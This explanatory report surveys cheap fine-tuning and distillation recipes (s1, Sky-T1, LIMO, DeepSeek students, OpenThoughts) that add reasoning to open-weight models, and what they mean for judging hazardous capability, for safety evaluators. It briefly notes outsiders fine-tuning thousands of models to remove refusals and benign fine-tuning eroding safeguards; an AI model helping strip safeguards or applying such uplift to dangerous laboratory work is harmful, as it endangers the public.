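# Cheap addition of reasoning skill to open-weight base models by outsiders, and how to judge the hazard of such models

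## What a base model is, what the reasoning stage adds, and why evaluators care

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and train further because its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, are public. Developers often release several versions, which may include the base model. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the final training that makes it an assistant or a reasoner. Since January 2025, people outside the developing companies have repeatedly trained open-weight models to work through a problem at length before answering, in some cases for tens or hundreds of dollars. This matters to anyone judging whether a model could help somebody do serious harm, because people may end up using a version that has had this training when the evaluated version had not.

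Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that outsiders can modify an open-weight model however they like, use it where nobody is monitoring it, and keep it whatever the developer later decides. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because other people have copies on their own machines.

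### One model through its training

The Olmo 3 family, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute published the data and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores at each stage for the smaller of the two sizes, which has seven billion parameters.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure shifts the parameters to make the token that came next a little more probable. The Olmo team did this over 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, scientific papers and code. The model learns some chemistry this way, without being taught it directly, because chemical knowledge improves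 its predictions of chemistry texts.

Mid-training is a late stage that continues the same text prediction on a smaller, selected collection. Olmo's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, with a lot of mathematics, code and questions with answers. About 8 billion of those tokens were reasoning written by other language models. Olmo was then trained on another 50 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents, to extend the length of text it can handle. The result is still called a base model, so the label is a poor guide to whether a model was trained on step-by-step reasoning. Mid-training alone raised Olmo's score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, from 12 to 41 percent. It raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 62 to 67.

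After that, the base model can be trained in two ways. Instruction training turns it into an instruct model, which follows requests and answers them directly. The reasoning stage turns it into a reasoning model, which writes a reasoning trace (its step-by-step working) before the answer. The Olmo versions are named Instruct and Think. However, the team started Instruct from an early version of Think rather than directly from the base model, because that raised the scores, and then trained it to be brief. Olmo's Instruct is therefore probably stronger than an instruct model that never learned to reason at length.

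Two training methods do most of the work in the reasoning stage. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to reproduce given example responses. The Olmo team used about 2.3 million of them for the smaller model, and took much of the reasoning in them from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models by other developers. Training one model on the outputs of another, or on its output probabilities, is distillation; the model that supplies the reasoning is the teacher and the one that learns from it is the student. Reinforcement learning (RL) has no examples to copy. The model tries a problem several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. (Between the two the Olmo team put a round of preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses.)

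In *On-Policy Distillation*, an essay from the company Thinking Machines Lab, Lu (2025) compares reinforcement learning (RL) and distillation to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach: the player learns the result once per game, but not which move lost it. Distillation is more like watching a grandmaster. The student can learn from every move, but a novice seldom reaches the grandmaster's positions, and a student who makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes soon faces positions the lessons did not cover. The two methods may also teach different things. After comparing nine pairs of base and reasoning models, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, concluded that RL mostly teaches a model when to use habits it already has, such as checking and backtracking, while distillation adds new ones.

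The stages differ greatly in cost. For the larger Olmo model, with 32 billion parameters, the team needed about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The base model took about 47 of those days, and anyone who downloads it avoids paying for that computation. The remaining nine days covered everything after the base model, including several repeats of each stage to find good settings.

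Most users now expect developers to add a reasoning stage to a base model. Raschka (2026) observes in *Building Reasoning Models from the Ground Up* that almost all current language models are reasoning models or offer a reasoning mode.

### One sum, three replies

If the 834 pupils who study music at a school make up two-thirds of all its pupils, how many pupils does the school have? The answer is 1,251.

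In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to the smaller Olmo base model and made its reply begin with the word "Answer". The model immediately continued with 1002, which is wrong. A base model predicts how a text continues, which does not in itself lead it to work through a problem before answering. Wang and colleagues link the "Answer" opening to short question-and-answer documents in the training data, where a bare answer comes next.

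An instruct model would typically write two or three lines: if 834 is two-thirds, then one-third is 417, and three times 417 is 1,251. A reasoning model restates the problem, settles what the fraction applies to, sets up an equation and solves it, then checks that two-thirds of 1,251 is 834. Wang and colleagues got a correct, similarly deliberate reply of 335 tokens from the same base model by making it begin with a paragraph break and "Okay". So at least in this model, some of the reasoning ability is present before the reasoning stage.

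Long reasoning is mostly wasted on a sum this easy. It helps on problems where one mistake in twenty steps spoils the result and a model that rechecks its work can catch it. On MATH-500, a selection from the MATH problems, Wang and colleagues measured 92 percent for Olmo Instruct and 96.5 for Think. The gap is wider on AIME 2025, a harder contest for strong school pupils, where Ettinger and colleagues report 32.5 percent for Instruct and 64.6 for Think.

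### One try or many: pass@1 and pass@k

These percentages are pass@1 scores. A language model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it can answer the same question rightly on one occasion and wrongly on the next, and pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is right. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If the chance of success on one try is p, then all k tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, and pass@k is

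$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

which evaluators average over all the problems in a test, as in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026).

If a model solves a certain problem one time in ten, its pass@1 on that problem is 10 percent. The chance that sixteen tries all fail is 0.9 to the sixteenth power, or about 0.19, so its pass@16 is about 81 percent. The gap can also be large on a whole test. Wang and colleagues measured a pass@1 of 42 percent and a pass@16 of 94 percent for the smaller Olmo base model on MATH-500.

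A gap of that size warns an evaluator that the model can reach many answers it does not reliably give, so further training has considerable room to make those answers more frequent. But luck also raises pass@k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that when a task has a limited set of possible answers, enough tries will hit the right one without any real reasoning. On a four-option question, blind guessing reaches a pass@16 of 99 percent. Pass@k can also overstate a model's practical use, because somebody at a laboratory bench has no answer key. Sixteen suggestions of which one works are worth much less when each takes a week to try.

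### Why a low score may mislead

A dangerous practical task, such as producing a biological agent, requires knowledge of the materials, the conditions and what others have reported. It also requires skill in planning the work and in noticing and correcting problems. Troubleshooting, which means working out why a procedure such as a laboratory protocol failed and how to fix it, requires both.

A model gets its knowledge and its reasoning skill largely from different parts of its training. Casper and colleagues cite several studies to support the view that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. The reasoning stage strengthens planning and error correction. Olmo's scores loosely fit this division. From the released base model to Think, the MATH score rises from 40 to 95, while the score on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, rises from 67 to 78. Ettinger and colleagues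 used different test suites for base and finished models, so the comparison is rough, and some of the MMLU gain may come from reasoning about the options. Mid-training also blurs the division, since it supplies both facts and worked reasoning.

If a base model without a reasoning stage does badly on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, an evaluator cannot tell why from the score alone. The model may not know enough biology, in which case a cheap reasoning stage built on mathematics problems will not help much, because it does not teach biology. Or the model may know the biology but be unable to reason with it, in which case somebody else can add that skill after the release. The two cases call for very different decisions.

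To tell them apart, the evaluator needs elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to bring out the best performance the model can reach. The goal is to measure worst-case capability, the highest score the model reaches on a hazardous-capability test after any modification within a stated budget. The result depends heavily on that budget. A few hundred dollars is enough for an outsider to fine-tune a model on existing reasoning traces, but an outsider with many millions could train a new model from scratch and would hardly need the released one. The decision to release a model depends on marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what available models and tools already make possible. Even when worst-case capability is high, marginal risk may be small if an equally capable reasoning model is already free to download.

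A weakness in the argument is that the gains from the reasoning stage are best documented in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. No program can check an explanation of why a cell culture failed in the same way, and the cause may be something that nobody wrote down. Experiments are needed to find out whether skill gained on equations carries over to laboratory work, and how much evaluators should worry about a cheap reasoning stage depends heavily on the results.

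### What outsiders can change

An outsider with a released model can remove its refusals, add general reasoning, or train it for one domain. Evaluators need to distinguish these changes, since a test for one can miss the others.

Removing refusals means training a model further, or editing it in some other way, so that it no longer declines harmful requests. This is common. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Removing refusals gives the model no new knowledge or skill, but it does give users access to whatever the refusals had blocked.

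Domain-specific training trains the model on material and exercises from a single field, such as biology or computer intrusion. OpenAI did this with its own gpt-oss models before releasing them. This training can add knowledge as well as skill. It is also harder for the outsider, who has to find suitable data and know the field well enough to tell good answers from bad.

What follows is mainly about adding general reasoning, which requires neither dangerous material nor bad intent. The usual training data is mathematics and programming problems with solutions written by a stronger model, many of them free to download. Most people who do this training want a better model for ordinary purposes, and they often publish the result. A malicious user may therefore not need to train anything, because they can download a reasoning version that someone else made in good faith.

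In practice the changes can overlap. A determined person could make all three, and an outsider who only wanted better mathematics may weaken the model's refusals by accident, since Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe before. Still, an evaluator who removes a model's refusals and then records a low score has shown only that the model cannot do the task in its current form, and would need a separate test to find its score with a reasoning stage added.

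## Sky-T1, Bespoke-Stratos and s1: fine-tuning on a few thousand reasoning traces

In January and February 2025, three small teams turned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct into a reasoning model by supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces. Two teams used about 17,000 traces each, and the third used 1,000. Because they started from an instruct model, none of these runs is a pure case of adding reasoning to a base model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already solved around 80 percent of the MATH-500 problems before this training.

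### Sky-T1 and a change of teacher

*Sky-T1*, an announcement by the NovaSky group at the University of California, Berkeley, describes fine-tuning a model on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open-weight reasoning model from Alibaba. The group gave QwQ competition mathematics and programming problems and discarded every trace that ended in a wrong answer or in code that failed its tests. It then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rewrite the rest in a uniform layout. Training for three passes over about 17,000 traces took 19 hours on eight Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which would cost about $450 to rent. The fine-tuned model solved 13 of the 30 problems on the AIME 2024 contest (43.3 percent), up from 5 (16.7 percent) before training.

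NovaSky's models with 7 and 14 billion parameters gained little from the training and often repeated themselves. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 43.3 percent after an earlier run on 3,000 to 4,000 mathematics problems, but fell to 36.7 percent when the group added programming problems. It recovered only after they added harder problems in both fields. NovaSky suspects that mathematics and code call for different styles of reasoning. That may be right, but a drop of two test problems is weak evidence for it.

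Bespoke Labs then repeated the recipe with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher. According to *Bespoke-Stratos*, generating the new traces took an hour and a half, and they were tidy enough to use without rewriting. The company also changed the filter, because NovaSky's answer-matching program had been rejecting many correct mathematics solutions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of solutions kept rose from 25 to 73 percent. The resulting model scored 63.3 percent on AIME 2024, 20 points above Sky-T1. A version with 7 billion parameters went from 10 to 20 percent, so small models could gain something after all. It is unclear how much of these gains came from the teacher and how much from the filter, since both changed at once.

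### s1, from question pool to finished model

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest method that would still produce strong reasoning. They collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half came from a collection of online mathematics problems, and the rest included science olympiads, law school entrance tests, crosswords and Stanford's doctoral examinations in probability. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generated a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. They removed questions that shared eight consecutive words with the tests they planned to use.

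The team then cut the pool in stages. It dropped questions for which the request to Gemini had failed, leaving 54,116, and then badly formatted ones, leaving 51,581. It put 384 examples from sources it trusted straight into the final set. To select for difficulty, it had two Qwen2.5 instruct models attempt every question and removed any that either model got right, leaving 24,496. To select for diversity, it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the questions by field. A program then repeatedly picked a field at random and drew a question from it, favouring questions with long traces, until the set reached 1,000. The final set included 109 geometry questions and 41 biology questions. The team kept traces with wrong answers, and it graded only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 as correct.

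The training is ordinary next-token prediction, except that the question does not count towards the loss, the quantity that training reduces. If $x$ is the question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the trace followed by the answer, the loss for one example is

$$-\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log p(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the teacher's tokens, so training teaches the model to continue a question as Gemini would, but not to write questions. Five passes over the 1,000 examples in batches of 16 came to 315 updates and took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

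The team also controlled how long the trained model thinks, using a method it calls budget forcing. The model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. The software can insert that marker early to make the model answer from its reasoning so far, or block the marker and write "Wait" to make it think longer. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry"; after "Wait", it went through the letters again and found three.

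This works less well than the example suggests. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that accuracy rises with thinking length mostly because the software cuts shorter runs off before the model has finished. Models with no reasoning stage show the same pattern. Adding "Wait" gave erratic results. s1's score rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, as the model switched between answers to the same problem. A user without an answer key would not know when to stop. The best-known s1 scores also use the setting that did best on each benchmark, which was four rounds of "Wait" on AIME and two on MATH-500. The scores without budget forcing are a fairer measure of what the fine-tune did.

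### Gains in mathematics and in science

In *LIMO*, a fourth team (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) soon used even fewer examples, training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems with carefully chosen solutions. The table gives percentage scores before and after training for all four teams' models, and for s1.1, a second version of s1 trained on R1's traces instead of Gemini's. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts in the relevant field scored 69.7 percent on it.

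| Model | Traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 16.7 → 43.3 | 76.2 → 82.4 | 45.5 → 56.8 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-32B | 17,000 | 63.3 after | 93.0 after | 58.1 after |
| s1, no budget forcing | 1,000 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 92.6 | 49.0 → 56.6 |
| s1.1, no budget forcing | 1,000 | 26.7 → 56.7 | 84.0 → 94.4 | 49.0 → 60.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 16.5 → 57.1 | 79.4 → 94.8 | 48.0 → 66.7 |

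The "before" scores for the same model differ because the teams used different prompts and settings. LIMO's AIME figures are the steadiest, as they average 16 attempts at each problem. AIME 2024 scores may also overstate these models' ability, because on the 2025 contest s1 scored only 26.7 percent and s1.1 scored 50. Part of that drop is due to a harder contest, since R1 also fell, from 79.8 to 70.

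In every run with both scores reported, mathematics gained more than science. s1 gained 23 points on AIME and under 8 on GPQA. Mathematics also gained more when measured by the share of errors removed, which accounts for different starting scores. Fine-tuning s1 removed over half of the model's errors on MATH-500, about a third on AIME and about a seventh on GPQA. Moving from Sky-T1 to Bespoke-Stratos added 20 points on AIME and 1.3 on GPQA. Olmo 3's reasoning stage also helped more in mathematics than on a test that depends heavily on knowledge.

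The size of the science gain is less certain than its direction. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared s1 with a version trained on the whole pool, their 95 percent interval for the difference on GPQA ran from about −7 to +9 points, so s1's gain of 7.6 points is close to what chance could produce. A gain is more believable because every team saw one. s1 is also a poor test of whether mathematics training carries over to science, because its training set included science questions, some of them from the part of GPQA outside the Diamond set. LIMO is a cleaner test because it was trained only on mathematics. It still gained 19 points on GPQA, the largest science gain of the group, so some of the skill seems to carry over, at least to written exam questions.

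### What the run cost

The s1 run took 26 minutes on 16 processors, or 6.9 processor-hours. NovaSky's $450 for 152 processor-hours is $2.96 an hour, and at that price the s1 run would have cost about $20.50. Muennighoff gave TechCrunch a figure of about $20, quoted in *Researchers Created an Open Rival to OpenAI's o1 'Reasoning' Model* (Bailey, 2025). Headlines gave a higher figure, as in SiliconANGLE's *New LLM developed for under $50 outperforms OpenAI's o1-preview* (2025).

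A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens and the model saw them five times, so the total is about

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 4.7 \times 10^{6}) \approx 4.5 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. Sixteen H100s running flat out for 26 minutes could do about $2.5 \times 10^{19}$, so the run used a little under a fifth of what the hardware could deliver, which is believable for a short job that nobody had tuned for speed. The base stage of the larger Olmo 3 model, which is about the same size, took more than 160,000 times as many processor-hours.

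The $20 therefore leaves out nearly everything that made the run possible. Alibaba had paid for the pretrained model and its instruction training, and Google had paid for the teacher. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of R1, the teacher of Bespoke-Stratos and s1.1, at $300,000. That is too little to include R1's base model, judging by the roughly $2.3 million that Olmo's much smaller base model would cost.

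The price also leaves out the team's own preparation. Gemini wrote about 210 million tokens of reasoning for the full pool, of which training used 4.7 million. Two Qwen models attempted more than 50,000 questions, and Claude graded the attempts. The team also trained comparison models to test whether its selection rules helped. The largest run, on all 59,000 examples, took 394 processor-hours, or nearly $1,200 at the same hourly price, and produced a model that did about as well as s1. Salaries are left out too. That omission is large for LIMO, because all its authors examined the candidate solutions together after cutting down a pool of tens of millions of problems.

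Someone who only wants to repeat the run pays for none of this, because the Qwen model, the code and the 1,000 traces are free to download. An evaluator can therefore estimate that adding general reasoning costs an outsider about $20. The cost would be higher in a field where nobody has published traces, because the outsider would have to collect and select new ones.

Generating and filtering traces may also be getting faster. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Weeks to Hours* that this usually takes weeks of computation, and they cut it to hours. The teacher model first writes only the opening of each trace, and they estimate whether the full trace would be useful from how badly the student model predicts that opening. The teacher then writes full traces only for the chosen problems. With 5,000 examples, they matched the results from a filtered set of 89,000.

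It is also doubtful how much careful selection matters. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples drawn at random from s1's pool scored 90.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 84 before fine-tuning and 93 for s1, although it reached only 36.7 percent on AIME. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) compared a random set of 1,000 traces with one picked for its similarity to the test questions. The picked set scored 5 points higher on hard problems, but doubling the number of traces gained 7. However, a survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that quality and structure matter more than quantity and that fewer than 1,000 examples are often enough. Both can be true if selection matters most when the set is very small. More traces still help. DeepSeek fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model of this size on 800,000 examples, and it reached 72.6 percent on AIME 2024.

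### How much depends on the starting model

Nearly all the small fine-tunes of early 2025 started from an instruct model. Among the projects that *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares, only DeepSeek's distilled models and one other series started from Qwen2.5 base models. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a base model would gain as much from the same $20 of fine-tuning.

The result depends heavily on the starting model. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older Alibaba model of the same size, on the same 817 examples. It scored 10 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1 percent for the newer model. They attribute the difference to the newer model's pretraining, which included more and better mathematics and code. The two models also had different instruction training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, but it does show that 817 traces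 are not enough to produce strong reasoning in every model of this size.

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, the academic paper behind Sky-T1, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight models, including Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 17,000 R1 traces. Seven of the eight improved noticeably. The team also found that a model's pass@k before fine-tuning, the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries, roughly predicts how much it will gain from the traces. On a set of olympiad problems, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did about as well on one try as the original did with the best of 2 to 16 tries. Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10 percent of these problems even with eight tries, and it gained little from the traces.

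In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained a newer base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on the 1,000 traces of s1.1 and measured 42 percent on AIME 2024, 57 on GPQA Diamond and 92 on MATH-500. So a thousand traces can be enough to reach such scores with a base model a quarter the size of s1, at least if its developer had already trained it heavily on reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning s1 likewise only activated an ability from pretraining, which experiments on untouched base models can test more directly.

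### What the student learns from a trace

Li and colleagues also tested which features of a trace the student needs. They took 4,618 correct QwQ traces for mathematics problems, damaged them, and trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged set. To change the content of individual steps, they swapped in traces with wrong answers, replaced digits with random ones, or deleted sentences with words such as "wait" and "but". To change the structure, they shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. The table shows the average score on four mathematics tests.

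| Training traces | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.2 |
| Correct traces, unaltered | 66.3 |
| Traces that end in wrong answers | 63.1 |
| 70 percent of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All sentences with "wait", "but" and similar removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

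Training on traces with wrong answers or mostly random digits lowered scores by only three or four points. Shuffling the steps wiped out nearly all the gain, and deleting or replacing steps left the model worse than before training. The model trained on shuffled traces still wrote long replies in the vocabulary of reasoning, but over 92 percent of them opened with something like "Alternatively" or "Wait", when there was nothing yet to reconsider. The student model seems to learn how each step depends on the one before, as when it tries something, checks it, and goes back if it fails.

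The claim in the paper's subtitle, that structure and not content is what matters, is a little too strong. When every digit was random, the score fell to 2.7 percent, so the content has to make some sense. The student model also already knew arithmetic, so it could presumably learn the habit of checking sums from an example where the sum was wrong. Errors would do more harm to a model that was learning facts from the traces. Still, the result removes one obstacle for outsiders. If unchecked traces teach nearly as well as checked ones, someone could build a training set in a field like biology, where no program can mark the answers, though nobody in these experiments tried that.

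Li and colleagues got similar scores with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here less than 5 percent of the total. This reduces the memory needed for training. However, a reasoning model costs more to run because it writes much longer replies. On AIME problems, the average reply grew from 825 tokens to about 15,900.

In September 2026, Hwang and colleagues examined whether the student model needs the whole trace. They split the s1.1 traces into steps at blank lines, kept the first 100 and last 100 steps of each, and dropped the steps in between, which made up about a fifth of all tokens. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 75.2 percent on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500 after training on the shortened traces, and 73.5 percent after training on the full ones. Most of this small gain comes from four more correct answers in 90 attempts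 at AIME problems, so it is safer to conclude that the middle steps made no difference than that removing them helped.

Deleting steps did more damage in the earlier experiment, but Li and colleagues removed steps throughout the trace, which broke the connections between many neighbouring steps. A single cut in the middle breaks only one connection. When Hwang and colleagues kept a random selection of steps instead, the average fell to 70.9. They classify the middle of a trace as mostly deduction and backtracking, and they think much of it consists of attempts that the teacher later abandoned. Removing the opening, where the teacher plans, or the end, where it settles on an answer, did more harm.

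Summarizing the traces to shorten them worked badly. The average dropped to 60.1 percent when Claude condensed each passage to about half its length, and to 49.6 percent when Gemini did the condensing. A developer that shows users only summaries of its model's reasoning may therefore be giving imitators much poorer material than the original traces. Cutting out the middle also has limits. With only 1,000 examples, it helped models that were already fairly capable but did not help weaker ones. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models' inability to fill in the missing steps.

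## DeepSeek-R1's students and OpenThoughts: distillation on a large scale

DeepSeek-R1, the teacher model for Bespoke-Stratos and s1.1, is an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in January 2025 along with six much smaller reasoning models. DeepSeek made these by fine-tuning Alibaba and Meta models, five of them base models, on about 800,000 examples, some 800 times as many as s1 used. DeepSeek had far more money than most outsiders, but it had no part in building the models it fine-tuned.

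### How DeepSeek made the examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 in stages. The team fine-tuned the company's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and then applied RL, mostly on problems whose answers a program could check. The partly trained R1 then wrote the reasoning traces, attempting each problem several times, and the team kept only correct attempts. When a program could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3, an instruct model built on the same base, compared the attempt with a reference answer. The team also discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.

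About 600,000 reasoning examples remained. The team added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data. The combined 800,000 examples average 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion in total. Roughly 395,000 are mathematics and 211,000 are programming. Only 10,124, or 1.3 percent, are science questions, so a student model that improves in biology probably learned little biology from this set.

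DeepSeek trained each student on the 800,000 examples for two or three passes, using only supervised fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues expected RL to raise the students' scores substantially but left that work to others. After learning from the same examples, R1 got another round of RL, in which DeepSeek rewarded harmless answers as well as correct ones. The students did not get this round, so any tendency they have to refuse harmful requests must come from the examples or from the original developers' training of the models.

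### Six students

The table lists the students by starting model and gives their percentage scores after training. It includes GPT-4o, which has no reasoning stage, for comparison. The two Qwen2.5-Math models are base models that Alibaba had trained further on mathematical text.

| Starting model | Type | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base, extra mathematics | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
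| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base, extra mathematics | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | base | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | base | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o (not a student) | instruct | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |

Three of these were ordinary base models, and all three became strong at competition mathematics without instruction training first. The most surprising result is that Llama-3.1-8B solved half the AIME problems after training on 800,000 examples, because a Llama model of this size had gained little from 17,000 traces in the Berkeley experiments of Li and colleagues. An evaluator who sees no improvement after a small fine-tune of a base model therefore cannot conclude that a larger fine-tune would also fail.

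The scores also fit the idea that a student learns how to reason from the traces but relies mostly on the knowledge it already had. The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but scored 16 points lower on GPQA Diamond. From 14 to 70 billion parameters, AIME scores hardly change, while GPQA scores keep rising. The 32-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher, a half-finished R1, in mathematics, scoring 72.6 percent on AIME against 74.0, but it trailed on GPQA, with 62.1 percent against 70.7.

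R1 and DeepSeek-V3 offer another check, because DeepSeek built both on the same base model and only R1 has the full reasoning stage. On AIME 2024, R1 scores 79.8 percent and V3 scores 39.2, so R1 makes about two-thirds fewer errors. On GPQA, the scores are 71.5 and 59.1, so R1 makes about 30 percent fewer. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, they are 30.1 and 24.9, so R1 makes only about 7 percent fewer. The two models' other training also differed, but the error reductions rank as one would expect if a reasoning stage adds skill and very little knowledge.

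### Distillation or reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues also tested whether a model of this size could reach the same level by practice instead of by copying a teacher. They applied large-scale RL directly to the Qwen2.5-32B base model, using mathematics, programming and science problems. Training ran for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, so it made over five million attempts in total, some of them up to 32,768 tokens long.

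| Qwen2.5-32B after | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher than RL on every test, by 26 points on AIME and 17 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It was surely much cheaper too, since the student only had to train on existing traces, whereas in RL the model has to generate every attempt before it can be scored. The RL run was decent by the standards of the time, with results about level with those of QwQ-32B-Preview, Sky-T1's teacher.

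DeepSeek was less successful with RL on smaller models. Early attempts on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME results, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3 percent, well below the 55.5 percent of the distilled student of that size.

The comparison is a little unfair to RL because it leaves out the roughly $300,000 that DeepSeek spent training the teacher, about two-thirds of it on an experimental predecessor trained by RL alone. Outsiders can use the teacher for free, but they depend on whatever teachers exist. Guo and colleagues think going beyond the current limits may still take stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

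### Rebuilding the recipe

DeepSeek published the six students but not the 800,000 examples it trained them on. OpenThoughts, a project of 50 researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington, Bespoke Labs and other institutions, aimed to build a public dataset at least as good. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes the result.

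OpenThoughts divided building a training set into six stages and ran more than 1,000 experiments to find the best choice at each. In a typical experiment, the researchers changed one stage and kept the others fixed, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. They then used the best choice in their experiments on the next stage. They held back four more tests until the end to check that the recipe also worked on tests they had not used to choose it.

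| Stage | What the team compared | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of questions | 27 for programming, 21 for mathematics, 14 for science | The best and worst programming sources were 17 points apart |
| Mixing of sources | The best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 | For programming, two sources averaged 41.3 and sixteen averaged 36.4 |
| Choice of questions | Difficulty as judged by a model, length of a model's answer, older text filters | Hard questions and those with long answers beat a random choice by about 4 to 6 points |
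| Answers per question | 1, 4 or 16 | Often little difference, so the team used 16 to get more examples |
| Filtering of answers | Checks by a GPT model, agreement between answers, length and others | No clear gain over keeping everything |
| Teacher | R1, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | QwQ-32B was best |

In these experiments, a student did better with many questions from one or two good sources than with a mix of many sources. This runs against the thinking behind s1, whose team had worked to cover many fields. The tests may partly explain the result, because breadth does little to raise the score on any of them.

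One comparison in the first stage bears on whether reasoning carries over from one subject to another. Before training, the student averaged about 29 percent on the science tests. Training on traces for questions from the best mathematics source raised the average to 45.6 percent. Training on traces for questions from the best science source, a set that a language model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks, raised it to 45.3, so the mathematics helped with science as much as the chemistry did. Training on one collection of biology questions lowered the average to 21.1.

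That is better evidence of carry-over than LIMO's 19-point gain on GPQA, because it comes from one team comparing many training sets on one student. But it is still evidence about exams, and one of the two science tests, JEEBench, comes from an Indian engineering entrance exam that includes mathematics. The untrained model's starting score on GPQA is also doubtful. It got 24.6 percent, about what guessing would score on four-option questions, and a model that knows any science should do better. It may have failed to put its answers in the form the marking program expected, in which case some of the apparent gain is better formatting.

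Outsiders with a good teacher model can apparently skip checking its answers. For mathematics, training on answers that a GPT model had approved gave an average of 40.0, while training on a random selection of the same size gave 41.6. Li and colleagues had likewise found that training on traces with wrong answers works nearly as well as training on correct ones. However, R1 answers most school and olympiad mathematics problems correctly, so even an unfiltered set is mostly correct. These experiments do not cover subjects in which the teacher is usually wrong.

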